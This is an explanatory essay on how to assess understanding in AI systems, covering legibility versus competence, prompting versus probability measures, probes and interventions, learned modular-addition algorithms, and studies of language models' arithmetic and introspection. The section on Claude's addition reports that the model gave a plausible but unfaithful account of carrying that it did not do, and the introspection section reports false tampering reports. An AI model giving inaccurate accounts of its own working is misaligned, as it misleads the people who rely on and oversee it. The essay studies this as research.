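# Assessing understanding in AI systems whose strategies people cannot read

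## Legibility, competence and the evidence for understanding

People who rely on an AI system often want to know whether it understands its task or merely produces right answers. They usually judge from evidence meant for human readers: exam results, the system's explanation of an answer, the working it writes out, and the labels researchers attach to its internal parts. This kind of evidence works fairly well between people because they can assume that others solve problems in roughly the same way they do, but that assumption may not hold for machines.

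Suppose two programs add whole numbers. The column adder works as a schoolchild does. For 48 + 37, it adds 8 and 7, writes 5, carries 1 and gets 85. The opaque adder also gets 85, but it does so by combining the digits with thousands of stored numbers, and a teacher who inspected every intermediate result would find no carry or other textbook step. Each program gets a thousand test sums right. What would show that either one understands addition?

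The thousand right answers cannot distinguish the two programs. The teacher's recognition of the carrying method does not settle much either, since a program can carry correctly in two-digit sums and fail on three-digit ones. It would help to test the programs on longer sums and on word problems that require addition without naming it, or to alter an intermediate step and see what happens to the answer.

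Understanding in a system is also different from people's understanding of that system. The teacher grasps the column adder at once and may never grasp the opaque adder, but so far that is a fact about the teacher. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, similarly distinguish understanding in a language model from understanding with one, where a person uses the model to make sense of something else. (A language model is a program that developers train on large amounts of text to predict what comes next.) The main question here is about understanding in the system. People's understanding of the system also matters because all the evidence depends on a human judge, who has to pick the test, read the explanation or name the internal part. It is not obvious how far a verdict can go beyond what the judge can follow.

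A system's strategy is the procedure it uses to get from input to answer. A strategy is legible if a competent human reader can follow it using concepts they already have. Legibility therefore depends on the reader, so carrying in addition is legible to anyone who went to school but was not always legible. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2026) adapts the distinction between performance and competence that the linguist Noam Chomsky drew in 1965. Performance is how closely observed behaviour meets the standard of success on a task. Competence is the underlying capacity to meet that standard under good conditions. A student can perform well without competence by cheating, or perform badly despite knowing the material because they panic. Millière and Rathkopf define competence by what a system can compute and avoid the word "knowledge" to prevent the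 objection that the distinction only makes sense for people.

### Four combinations

A strategy can be legible or illegible, and the competence it gives can be general (covering the whole range of the task) or brittle (covering only cases like those in the test). All four combinations are possible, as examples from addition show.

The column adder is legible and general, provided it carries correctly at any length. A program that adds each column but never carries is just as easy to follow, but brittle. It gets 12 + 34 right but prints 75 for 48 + 37, and it would get a perfect score on a test that happened to contain no carries. Such a strategy is a shortcut, a pattern that gives right answers on the test items but fails on other instances of the same task. A giant table of memorised sums, which is Millière and Rathkopf's example of missing competence, is also legible but brittle, because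 looking up an answer is easy to follow but the table has no answer for a sum outside it.

If the opaque adder worked for numbers of any size, its strategy would be illegible but general. Millière and Rathkopf imagine such a model, with an addition algorithm unlike the human one, and argue that it could count as competent. They use the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for treating a non-human strategy as proof that competence is missing. The opaque adder's strategy might equally be illegible and brittle, a patchwork of correlations that fits two-digit sums but fails at five digits.

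Grammar may offer a real case of that last kind, though not a clean one. *FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026) tests whether language models can still tell acceptable sentences from unacceptable ones when the words are rare. For example, "splicers weren't readjusted" is acceptable English, but "splicers weren't flounced" is not, because "flounce" doesn't take an object. On two kinds of passive sentence, the average accuracy of six models was above 90 per cent with common words and fell by about 14 and 15 points with very rare ones. Accuracy on subject-verb agreement fell much less. White and Arase measured the models' judgements, not the strategy behind them. In the sentence types where the models declined, three native speakers also did worse on rare words, choosing correctly in 88 per cent of the pairs they felt able to decide, down from 98 per cent, so some of the models' decline is due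 to the sentences being harder.

Someone who judges understanding by legibility alone will be right about two of the four combinations of legibility and competence. They will give too much credit to the non-carrying program and too little to a general but opaque adder.

### Why a poor score does not prove missing competence

An easy test can make a brittle system look competent. A test can also hide competence when an auxiliary factor, meaning something other than the ability being tested, lowers the score. A pupil who fails at mental arithmetic but succeeds with pen and paper lacked working space, so the failure is weak evidence that the pupil can't do the mathematics.

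The best-known demonstration for language models concerns grammar. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, took pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs", and tested each model in two ways. In one test, they asked the model to answer 1 or 2 to indicate which sentence was more grammatical, and presented every pair in both orders so that a bias toward answering "1" would not improve its score. In the other, they checked whether the model gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability, without asking it anything. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and multiplying the probabilities of the words in a sentence gives a probability for the whole sentence.

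Hu and Frank tested 13 openly available models, with between 1 and 70 billion parameters (the stored numbers that training adjusts), both by comparing the probabilities the models assigned and by asking them questions. Comparing probabilities generally gave better scores, and the gap tended to shrink as models grew, though the statistical evidence for this is weak for grammar (p = 0.046) and much stronger for predicting the last word of a passage. On grammar, asking gave results barely above chance at every size in two of the five model families. A researcher who had only asked would have concluded that those models cannot tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. But answering the question also requires skills other than grammar, because a model must interpret an instruction, keep track of two numbered sentences and turn a preference into a digit. Hu and Frank borrow this idea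 from the study of children, where infants of six to nine months look towards an object when someone names it, well before they can say the name.

In an earlier experiment, *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, Hu and Levy (2023) used pairs like "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". They also concluded that a model's failure when asked is not conclusive evidence that it lacks a piece of grammar. The same caution applies beyond grammar, for example to false-belief tests, which use a story about a character who believes something untrue. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a model not trained to follow instructions may be unable to reply in the required format but still show the relevant competence in the probabilities it assigns to alternative endings.

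Probabilities are an imperfect measure too, because a sentence can be probable for reasons unrelated to grammar. "The key to the cabinets are on the table" is ungrammatical, but people often make that mistake, and it is almost certainly more common than many correct sentences with odd meanings. Using closely matched pairs reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. Probabilities also lose their advantage over answers in larger models. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 models and found that those below 70 billion parameters did better when judged by their probabilities, while those at or above that size did better when asked.

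By 2026 the reversal could be very large. White and Arase report that a version of Google's Gemma 4 with extra training in following instructions scored 58.9 per cent when judged by probability and 88.3 per cent when asked yes-or-no questions. They suspect that the training shifts probabilities towards dialogue, so that the probability of a bare sentence is no longer a good measure of whether it is grammatical.

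*Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (Pasternak, 2026) proposes and tests a similar explanation. Pasternak used pairs of sentences that differ only in which word is stressed, such as "Lucy only SWAM yesterday" and "Lucy only swam YESTERDAY", with a context that makes one of them right. Small models again did better on probabilities than when asked to choose. The largest Gemma 4 model he tried reached 95.3 per cent when asked, far above its score by probability. He suggested that models seldom produce capitals or bold type unprompted, so both sentences are improbable for reasons of style and the comparison gets noisy. If so, stranger markings should lower the probability scores more than the scores for answers. This happened when he replaced the capitals with random strings of symbols, and the number of cases in which asking clearly beat probabilities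 rose from five to twelve. Whether asking or measuring probabilities hides more competence therefore depends on the model and the material.

One auxiliary factor, separate from the wording of the question, is how much computation a model does before it answers. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that can repeat its internal computation a variable number of times. It had to fill in the missing word in an item about someone who put glow sticks in jars and had to buy larger jars because something was too big. After a few repetitions the model favoured "jars", and after more it favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks". The question and the model's weights were the same throughout.

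The danger is that researchers could blame any failure on an auxiliary factor. Millière and Rathkopf offer a criterion: a factor is auxiliary if the failure originates in parts of the system that do not explain its successes. Researchers can disagree about how to apply this criterion. Models that did well on letter puzzles (if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?) did worse when Lewis and Mitchell shuffled the alphabet, which they took as a sign that the models lack a general capacity for analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that a shuffled alphabet requires counting positions, which language models do badly and which is a separate skill from analogy. Their reply is convincing only to the extent that scores recover when the models get help with counting. Hu and Frank's case is stronger because they removed the obstacle and the scores improved.

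### Explanations and internal activity

Since scores mislead in both directions, an evaluator may also ask the system how it got its answer. The reply may be plausible, meaning that a human reader finds it convincing, without being faithful, meaning that it matches the strategy the system used. For example, a language model asked what is wrong with "Every child have studied" will probably reply that "every child" takes a singular verb. A teacher would accept that explanation, but its quality doesn't show whether the model used the rule when it assigned the sentence a low probability.

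Song and colleagues have evidence that a model's answers about what it knows can differ from its internal knowledge, although they studied bare choices and not explanations in prose. If a model's answers about grammar were reports on its own internal knowledge, they should match that model's probabilities better than they match those of a near-twin, such as the same model with a different random starting point. They found no such advantage, although, as Pasternak points out, this does not prove that none exists. Answers and probabilities also agreed only weakly within a single model, at about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

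Instead of asking a model questions, researchers can look inside it. A language model processes each word of a sentence in a series of stages, each of which produces a long list of numbers. These lists are the model's internal activity. People can't read them directly, but they contain patterns. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents in this activity. Beckmann and Queloz recount how researchers at Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of the company's models. The pattern appeared when text mentioned the bridge, under various descriptions and in various languages, and when the model was shown pictures of it.

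Researchers can search for a property with a probe, a small model they train to predict the property from a system's internal activity. In *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, Li and Kim (2026) used about the simplest possible probe on 25 language models. They averaged the internal activity for many grammatical sentences, did the same for ungrammatical ones, and checked which average the activity for a new sentence more closely resembled. To make sure the method was not finding patterns in noise, they built the same probe from sentences with shuffled labels and required the real one to do clearly better.

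Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on language models' internal activity to distinguish ordinary sentences from versions damaged by inserting, deleting or shuffling words (*Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*). In standard English grammar tests, the probe separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences better than the models' own probabilities did. This suggests that a model's internal activity can contain a distinction that its probabilities reflect less clearly, although a probe cannot show that the model uses it.

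To test a proposed account of a model's strategy, researchers need a causal intervention, in which they change the model's internal activity and check whether its behaviour changes as the account predicts. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) did this with a small model of 70 million parameters in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*. Given "the men in the park", the model normally continues with a plural verb such as "are". When they removed the "plural noun" features from its activity at the word "men", it produced singular verbs instead. The corresponding features for the singular had less effect, which suggests that the model marks the plural and treats the singular as the default. A list of right answers would not have revealed this detail of its strategy. They also found that some features marking plural nouns had no effect on the verb. A probe could pick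 up these features as readily as the ones that do affect it.

*Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores* (Schiffman, 2026) describes a case similar to the puzzle of the two adders. Schiffman trained three small networks on the same prediction task from different random starting points. All three came close to the best possible accuracy, but their weights were so different that a reader comparing them would have guessed they used unrelated strategies. Schiffman then isolated a three-dimensional part of each network's 64-dimensional activity. Keeping only that part preserved the accuracy, and removing it reduced accuracy to chance. The parts carried almost exactly the same information in all three networks, but in different coordinates. A method that looks alien in the weights may therefore be familiar at another level of description, and a teacher who finds no carry in the opaque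 adder may have looked in the wrong place.

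## Modular addition: one task, several learned algorithms

Small neural networks that learn modular addition are real counterparts of the opaque adder. In modular addition, the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number p, the modulus. With p = 12, as on a clock face, 8 + 6 gives 2, because dividing 14 by 12 leaves 2. Researchers train a network on some of the possible sums, check that it also gets the others right, and then try to work out its strategy from its weights and internal activity.

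Researchers can understand these networks unusually well because the task is tiny and its mathematics is already known. With p = 113 there are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions, so a researcher can run the network on all of them and record every internal number. One or two layers are enough to solve the task. Because the numbers wrap around, it makes sense to look for repeating waves in the weights, using a standard mathematical tool called the Fourier transform.

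### Memorised sums, then a general method

The classic account is *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, in which Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer (the type of network behind language models) on 30 per cent of the 12,769 sums and tested it on the rest. It soon got every training sum right but still failed the test. Its test accuracy climbed to nearly 100 per cent only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this late jump grokking, and Power and colleagues first reported it in 2022.

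Nanda and colleagues found that the trained network gives each number a position on a circle and adds by rotating. It used five such circles, each with a different spacing between neighbouring numbers. To check this, they removed parts of the network's output and measured its error. Error clearly increased when they removed any one of the five circles, and fell by 70 per cent when they removed everything except the five. This is strong evidence for the explanation, because it correctly predicted which parts would matter.

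They could then trace how the method formed during training. For the first 1,400 passes the network only memorised. Between 1,400 and 9,400 the general, circular method took shape, while the test score hardly moved. The score jumped between 9,400 and 14,000, as the network shed its memorised sums. The cause appears to be weight decay, a training rule that keeps shrinking the weights and so favours the circular method, which needs smaller ones. At pass 9,000 the circular method was already there, but the leftover memorised sums acted much like an auxiliary factor, and a tester who saw only the scores would have concluded that the network could not add.

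Later work extends this outline. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes an explanation by Varma and colleagues in which a memorising circuit competes with a general one and weight decay favours the more efficient of the two. They used it to predict, correctly, that a network can also lose the general method after learning it, or get stuck partway. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a network that had only memorised its training sums could also answer them in reverse order, such as 8 + 3 after seeing 3 + 8. It would have looked competent on a test made up mostly of reversed sums, but it failed completely on sums it had not seen in either order.

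It is less clear why training produces circles and waves at all. He et al. argue that waves of different frequencies compete within each neuron, and that the random starting weights determine which one dominates. According to *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026), training need not find waves just because a network can use them to represent the task, and earlier studies have not fully explained why it does.

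### Two ways to add on a circle

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) called the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues had described "Clock" and found a second one, "Pizza". Both begin by placing each number a on a circle at the angle wa, where w is 360° × k/p and the whole number k sets the spacing. The network stores the point as two coordinates, cos(wa) and sin(wa). On an ordinary clock face w is 30°, so 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°.

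The Clock algorithm adds the angles. For 8 + 6 the total is 420°, which is a full turn plus 60°, and 60° is the position of 2. Since the network has coordinates and not angles, it needs the school identity

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

and the matching one for the sine. It then gives each candidate answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct. For 8 + 6, the answer 2 scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side of the circle, scores −1. The network picks the highest.

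The identity requires multiplying a coordinate of one number by a coordinate of the other. A transformer can do this with attention, the component that sets how much of each input to pass on. A network without working attention can't multiply so easily, but it can use the Pizza algorithm, which needs only an average and some absolute values.

Pizza takes the midpoint between the two points. The coordinates of 8 are (−0.5, −0.87) and those of 6 are (−1, 0), so the midpoint is (−0.75, −0.43). This lies at 210°, at a distance of 0.866 from the centre. The angle is half of 420°, and doubling it gives 420° again, which is 60°, the position of 2. The general rule follows from another identity,

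cos x + cos y = 2 cos((x − y)/2) cos((x + y)/2),

and its counterpart for the sine. Together they put the midpoint on the line at half the total angle, at a distance of |cos(w(a − b)/2)| from the centre.

The midpoint sometimes lands on the far side of the centre, but doubling its angle still gives the right answer. For example, 1 + 1 is also 2, and its midpoint is at 30°, directly opposite 210°. Doubling either angle gives 60°. All pairs with the same answer lie along one line through the centre, and the area nearest to that line forms two opposite slices, hence the name.

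To double an angle t, the network can use the fact that |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. Absolute values are easy for ordinary neurons, which add up their weighted inputs and output the total if it is positive and zero if it is not (a rule called ReLU). The resulting score for a candidate c is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

This is the Clock score multiplied by the length of the midpoint. For 8 + 6, every score is 87 per cent of its Clock value, so 2 still has the highest score.

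The method fails for 1 + 7. The two numbers are at 30° and 210°, opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the circle and has no angle to double. The same happens with 2 + 8 and 3 + 9, although the three sums have different answers. Clock still works because it adds the angles, and 30° plus 210° is 240°, the position of 8.

Networks get around this by using several circles in parallel. Zhong and colleagues worked with p = 59, and the main circles in one of their Pizza networks had k = 17, 3 and 44. On the first circle, 1 and 27 are almost opposite, so their midpoint is only 0.03 from the center. On the other two, the distances are 0.53 and 0.34, and adding the scores from all three circles still gives the correct answer, 28, the highest total.

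Zhong and colleagues also found extra circles with doubled angles, which help exactly where the main circles are weak. On the clock face, doubling the angles of 1 and 7 puts both at 60°. The opposite direction, 240°, is the position of 8, so the network can recover the missing answer by subtracting the doubled circle's result.

### Telling the two apart

Zhong and colleagues compared two networks that solved the task. One had ordinary attention and used the Clock algorithm. In the other, they fixed the attention so that it always gave both inputs equal weight, and that network used the Pizza algorithm. Their tests therefore show how the two algorithms differ.

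In one test, the researchers slightly changed the stored point for a, then the one for b, and compared the effects on the scores. Both changes should have the same effect if the network uses only the midpoint, whereas with multiplication the effect of changing a depends on b. On a scale where 1 means identical effects, the result was 0.99 for the Pizza network and 0.33 for the Clock network. The extra factor in the Pizza formula predicts that the correct answer's score depends on a − b, so the researchers also measured this dependence. A value near 0 means strong dependence and a value near 1 means none. The result was 0.17 for the Pizza network and 0.85 for the Clock network.

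On each of the Pizza network's three main circles, the Clock formula explained about 75 per cent of the variation in the scores, and the Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent. With all but one circle removed, the Pizza network got 32.8 per cent of all sums right, and its accuracy fell to zero for particular values of a − b. It got 91.4 per cent right with three circles, and all of them right when the three doubled circles were also kept. The Clock network needed only three circles to get every sum right.

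The 75 per cent figure deserves some caution. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that the waves of the Clock account explain 81 per cent of the variation in artificial scores made with the Pizza formula, and the reverse comparison gives the same figure. A researcher who knew only the Clock formula could therefore have got a fairly good fit on a Pizza network and attributed the rest to noise. The paper used the dependence on a − b to classify its own networks, which all scored between 0.976 and 0.990, clearly on the Clock side.

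Both networks represent the numbers on a circle, so a probe that recovers each number's position would work on either one. A researcher who recognised the circle would be right about the structure but could easily be wrong about the algorithm, which depends on what the network does next with the two points. The mistake would matter in practice because only one of the algorithms is weak on pairs of numbers that lie opposite each other on the circle.

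Which algorithm a network learned depended on details of its design. When Zhong and colleagues gradually strengthened the attention, the networks switched quite sharply from Pizza to Clock, and wider networks switched at higher strengths. Even on this task, most networks fit neither description. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer networks and between 6 and 12 per cent of those with two to four layers passed a strict test for circles. The others arranged the numbers along lines or twisted curves, most of which Zhong and colleagues left for later study.

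### The middle layer as numerical integration

Researchers working on the Pizza account had run all the inputs and seen that the middle layer doubled the angle, but they couldn't explain how its hundreds of neurons did this together. In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proposed that the layer works out the area under a curve by adding up thin rectangles, a method called numerical integration.

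Each neuron has its own angle φ, which sets the inputs it responds to most strongly. In its effect on the scores the same neuron has the angle 2φ, and the neurons' angles are spread roughly evenly around the circle. Yip and colleagues treat each neuron as one rectangle. Its position is φ, its width comes from the neuron's weights, and its height is the neuron's response multiplied by its effect on the candidate c. With more and more neurons, the total area approaches

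∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c)),

where φ runs through a full turn. The right-hand side has the wave that the scores need, with the angle already doubled. (The length of the midpoint multiplies the whole thing and is left out here.)

In Yip and colleagues' main example, 512 neurons shared four frequencies, and the rectangles missed the true area by 3 to 5 per cent. They could also use the account to calculate a limit on the error without trying every input. Their limits were loose, at 48 to 70 per cent, but a list of the layer's outputs gives no such limit. Not every network fits the account. Of the 151 networks they trained, 100 had the same main frequency on the input and output sides of each neuron. Within those 100, the error was below 10 per cent for 82 per cent of the frequencies.

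They also explained why the final scores of their Pizza network fit the Clock formula better than the Pizza formula, with R² values of 0.98 and 0.86 (1 would be a perfect fit). When they counted only the contribution from the absolute-value part of the neurons' response, the order reversed, to 0.85 for Clock and 0.99 for Pizza. Most neurons also carry a weaker wave at double their main frequency. This wave raises the correct answer's score when the midpoint is close to the circle's center, much as the doubled circle does for 1 + 7. The final scores therefore hardly depend on a − b any more and look like a Clock's, even though the network does its main computation the Pizza way.

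### One more abstract algorithm

If the labels don't apply cleanly even within one network, the two algorithms may not be very different. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that Clock and Pizza are two versions of a more abstract algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem.

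Under the exact theorem, a number's remainders for several smaller moduli can determine the number. For example, p = 91 is 7 × 13. If the answer leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, it must be 3, 10, 17, 24 and so on. If it leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10, 23, 36 and so on. The only number below 91 on both lists is 10.

A neuron that follows a wave can do something similar. With p = 66, a wave that completes 11 cycles repeats every 6 numbers, so the neuron responds the same way to all numbers that have the same remainder when divided by 6. With p = 67, the wave no longer repeats exactly every 6 numbers, but 0, 6 and 12 still get similar responses. McCracken and colleagues call a family of nearly equivalent numbers like this an approximate coset. Each neuron favours one family of possible answers, neurons with other frequencies favour other families, and the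 correct answer is the one these families share.

They tested this on networks with one to four layers, with and without attention. Replacing the neurons' activity with simple waves left accuracy intact under a wide range of training settings. The number of frequencies grew with the logarithm of the modulus, as they had predicted, and with p = 66 the networks tended to learn frequencies that gave exact families. A table of memorised sums would fail these predictions. But the abstract algorithm specifies little more than picking a few frequencies, building waves from them and adding up their contributions to each possible answer. It covers both Clock and Pizza partly because it leaves out how the network combines a with b, which is the step where they differ.

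Much the same team later made the stronger claim that the pure Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in practice. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, trained 703 networks of each of four designs and studied the shape that activity in the first layer of neurons forms over all possible inputs. Clock should produce a circle and Pizza a filled disc. The networks with ordinary attention nearly always produced a disc, and so did a Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. Only the design that kept the two inputs separate produced another shape, a torus (the surface of a doughnut), and the disc is a flattened version of that torus.

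This result is less conclusive than it may seem. In the paper's own statistics, the test that compares the effects of changing a and b still shows a very strong difference between networks with ordinary attention and those with fixed attention, although it does not separate every pair. The two kinds of network seem to share their first stage and differ, to varying degrees, in how they use its output.

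### What "the same strategy" refers to

McCracken and colleagues suggest that much of the confusion comes from comparing networks at different levels of abstraction. They borrow David Marr's distinction between the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses and how its physical parts carry out that procedure. At the first level, all networks that add correctly are trivially the same. McCracken and colleagues place their abstract algorithm at this level, which is odd because it describes a procedure, though a very general one. Three levels are also too few. A single network may combine the contributions of several waves, double the angle of a midpoint and add up rectangles under a curve, and all of these descriptions can be true at once.

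*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) formally defines two accounts as equivalent if exactly the same networks implement them, given a fixed set of permitted translations between an account and a network's internal states. By this definition, Clock and Pizza can both be cases of the approximate remainder algorithm and still not be equivalent, if some network implements one and not the other. Equivalence also depends on which translations are permitted, so researchers have to choose a level of description before asking whether two strategies are the same.

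He and colleagues took a network trained with ReLU neurons and replaced the ReLU rule with others, without retraining. The network still got every sum right when the new rule took the absolute value, square or fourth power of the input. When the rule cubed the input or left it unchanged, accuracy fell to about 4 per cent, which is chance for p = 23. The strategy therefore depends only on a property that ReLU shares with the rules that worked (roughly, that part of the response is the same for an input and its negative), so a description of the strategy that required ReLU would be too specific.

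Whether people can read a network's strategy can also depend on how they describe it. Researchers who looked at networks trained on modular multiplication had reported waves of all frequencies and no clear pattern. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) extends the Clock account to these networks using the discrete logarithm, which turns multiplication into addition as an ordinary logarithm does. Without that idea, a researcher could have concluded that the networks had learned only a patchwork of correlations.

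A fairly abstract description of a network's algorithm may be enough to judge its competence. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) cites the modular addition circuit as an early example of a general mechanism that could justify trust beyond the tested cases, and adds that a language model reuses one addition mechanism for ordinary sums, months and weekdays. It hardly matters for judging competence whether the network multiplies coordinates or averages points, provided the mechanism controls the answers.

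Predicting where a network will be least certain requires a more detailed analysis. He and colleagues calculated the scores for an idealised version of their network that uses squaring instead of ReLU. Besides the peak at the correct answer, the scores have two false peaks about half as high, at a + a and b + b. For 8 + 6 with p = 23, the highest-scoring wrong answers are therefore 16 and 12, whereas a single Clock circle would suggest 13 and 15, the neighbours of the correct answer, 14.

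## Arithmetic and reasoning traces: models' own accounts of their working

The small networks that learn modular addition output only a number, so researchers have to examine their internals to work out their strategies. Language models can also add, and people can ask them how they did it, but their accounts can mislead in two opposite ways. Anthropic's model Claude once explained an addition in terms that any teacher would accept, although it had used a different method. Other models have written long stretches of working that no one can follow, and at least one of them did worse without it.

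### How Claude adds 36 and 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) examines Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Single neurons in such models often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret, so the researchers trained a replacement model in which 30 million features replace the neurons. Many of these features respond to one recognisable property, such as a number ending in 9. For any question, the researchers could then graph which features influence which others on the way to the answer.

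The model adds 36 and 59 using two kinds of path at once. One estimates the size of the answer. Some of its features respond to adding something near 57, others to adding something near 36 to something near 60, and these lead to a feature for sums near 92. The other path finds the last digit exactly. A feature for numbers ending in 9 feeds into one for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5. Like most people, the model has memorised the single-digit addition table.

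The paths meet shortly before the answer, where each makes the numbers that fit its result more likely. The number nearest 92 that ends in 5 is 95. Any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 5, so the estimate can be off by a few and still identify the right answer. Here it is off by three. The model never needs to carry a 1, because the estimate already includes whatever the carry would add to the tens.

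The memorised pairs are necessary because a feature, like a ReLU neuron, becomes active only if its inputs add up to a high enough total. Suppose a feature is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. The same four numbers also make up 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so the feature's totals for those two sums together equal its totals for the first two, and it must be active for at least one of them. It therefore cannot be active only when the sum is 5. The model needs an intermediate step with features that respond to particular pairs.

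The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers also had to test it on Claude itself, by reversing the activity of one group of features at a time. When they reversed the features for the 6 in 36, the model answered 98. The tens digit was still correct, and 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, reversing the features for the 9 should have produced 92, since 6 + 6 is 12, but the model answered 91. Reversing the features for the rough size of the two numbers disrupted the estimate but did not affect the last-digit path. The experiments support the division into two paths, though the account does not predict every wrong answer.

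The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was also active in texts that contain no written sum. In a table of astronomical observations, one period began at minute 6 and the earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the model predicted it would end at minute 45. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model had to predict the year, 1995, which is 36 years after 1959. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This reuse is good evidence of competence, though it doesn't show that the model can add numbers of any length.

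Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they stress that even their successes capture a small fraction of what the model does. Claude may well have other ways of computing 95 that the graph doesn't show.

### The explanation Claude gave

The researchers then asked the model for the sum again. When it answered 95, they asked how it got there. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. They traced this answer too and found the same features as before. The explanation is plausible but not faithful. The model does get the final 5 from the 6 and the 9, but nothing in the graph corresponds to carrying.

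Lindsey and colleagues think the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations that people had written, and separately learned to add in whatever way reduced its errors in training. If so, its explanation would have been much the same however it had reached 95.

The model's mistakes might not expose the mismatch. If the estimate fell below 90, the nearest number ending in 5 would be 85, which is also what a pupil gets by forgetting to carry. A teacher who saw that error would probably think it confirmed the model's account. An answer of 105 would be more revealing, because forgetting a carry never makes a sum too large.

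Researchers, too, sometimes expect good arithmetic to resemble school arithmetic. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) assumes that a model which adds arbitrary numbers correctly is probably doing something like the human algorithm, whereas systematic errors could point to superficial rules or memorised examples. But Claude's two paths are neither the school method nor simple recall of whole sums. In the paper's experiments on Llama 3 8B, an openly available model, different kinds of information about a sum appear at successive depths. This suggests that the model computes sums rather than remembering them, but does not show that it follows the school method.

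### Other models, other descriptions

Researchers have described arithmetic in other language models in several ways. *All for One* (2025) recounts work by Nikankin and colleagues, who found many rules of thumb, each good for a limited range of inputs, rather than a single algorithm. This resembles the account of Claude's arithmetic. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), named for separate modules rather than clock arithmetic, reports separate circuits for each digit position and confirms their role by intervening on them. It also describes a proposal by Kantamneni and Tegmark that language models place numbers on a helix and add them with a version of the Clock algorithm.

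Some models may do something like carrying when they add. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) studies sums of several numbers, and describes each column by the total of its digits and the carry that comes in from the right. It then tries to infer the model's values for both from the model's internal activity, including cases where the model gets the digit wrong. Failing to find carrying in one model's two-digit sums therefore does not rule it out for longer sums or for other models.

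These descriptions may be compatible, as those of the modular addition networks were. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) offers a sign of competence that depends less on finding a familiar step. In models that are good at arithmetic, attention components pass information along and layers of neurons combine it. Models that struggle with arithmetic lack this separation.

A strategy with many narrow parts can still be general if the parts overlap enough to cover the whole task. Beckmann and Queloz see the parallel use of very different mechanisms as a main way language models differ from human cognition, but not as a reason to deny that the models understand. They would ask which mechanisms carry out a given task, and whether those mechanisms connect the facts by a principle or only store them.

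### Training and testing self-reports

Claude gave its false account in response to an ordinary request for an explanation. Researchers have since tried stricter tests and trained models specifically to report on themselves.

To count as introspection, a model's report about itself must be accurate, and it must also come from something the model had registered about its own state before putting it into words. Accuracy alone is not enough because, as *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) points out, a model may correctly call itself a transformer just because its training included that description. In the best-known experiment on introspection in models, Lindsey added the internal pattern for a concept to the activity of Claude models and asked whether they noticed anything. The models detected the change with some accuracy.

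Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, suspected that models in such tests only notice that something is unusual. They added a condition in which the prompt alone pushed the model towards a concept, without anyone tampering with its internal activity. Four openly available models often reported tampering in this condition too, even when told to distinguish tampering from the effects of the prompt. They could not run the test on the Claude models Lindsey had tested, so the result weakens his interpretation without refuting it.

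Singh and colleagues also re-examined an experiment in which models learned to predict labels derived from their own internal activity. A simple classifier that saw only the input words did as well as the models. When the researchers scrambled the labels underlying the measure of internal activity, so that a sentence's wording no longer revealed the answer, the models' accuracy fell almost to what they would get by always guessing the more common label. A model's report can therefore match its internal activity even if the model worked out its answer from the question alone.

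Training can produce much better reports. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) changes one known item inside a model and asks the model what happened. It also includes sham trials in which nothing changes. A model trained for this task identified all 100 real changes, which were of kinds absent from its training, and all 100 shams. This mainly shows that a model can pass the test, so when an ordinary model fails, the test's design is not the cause.

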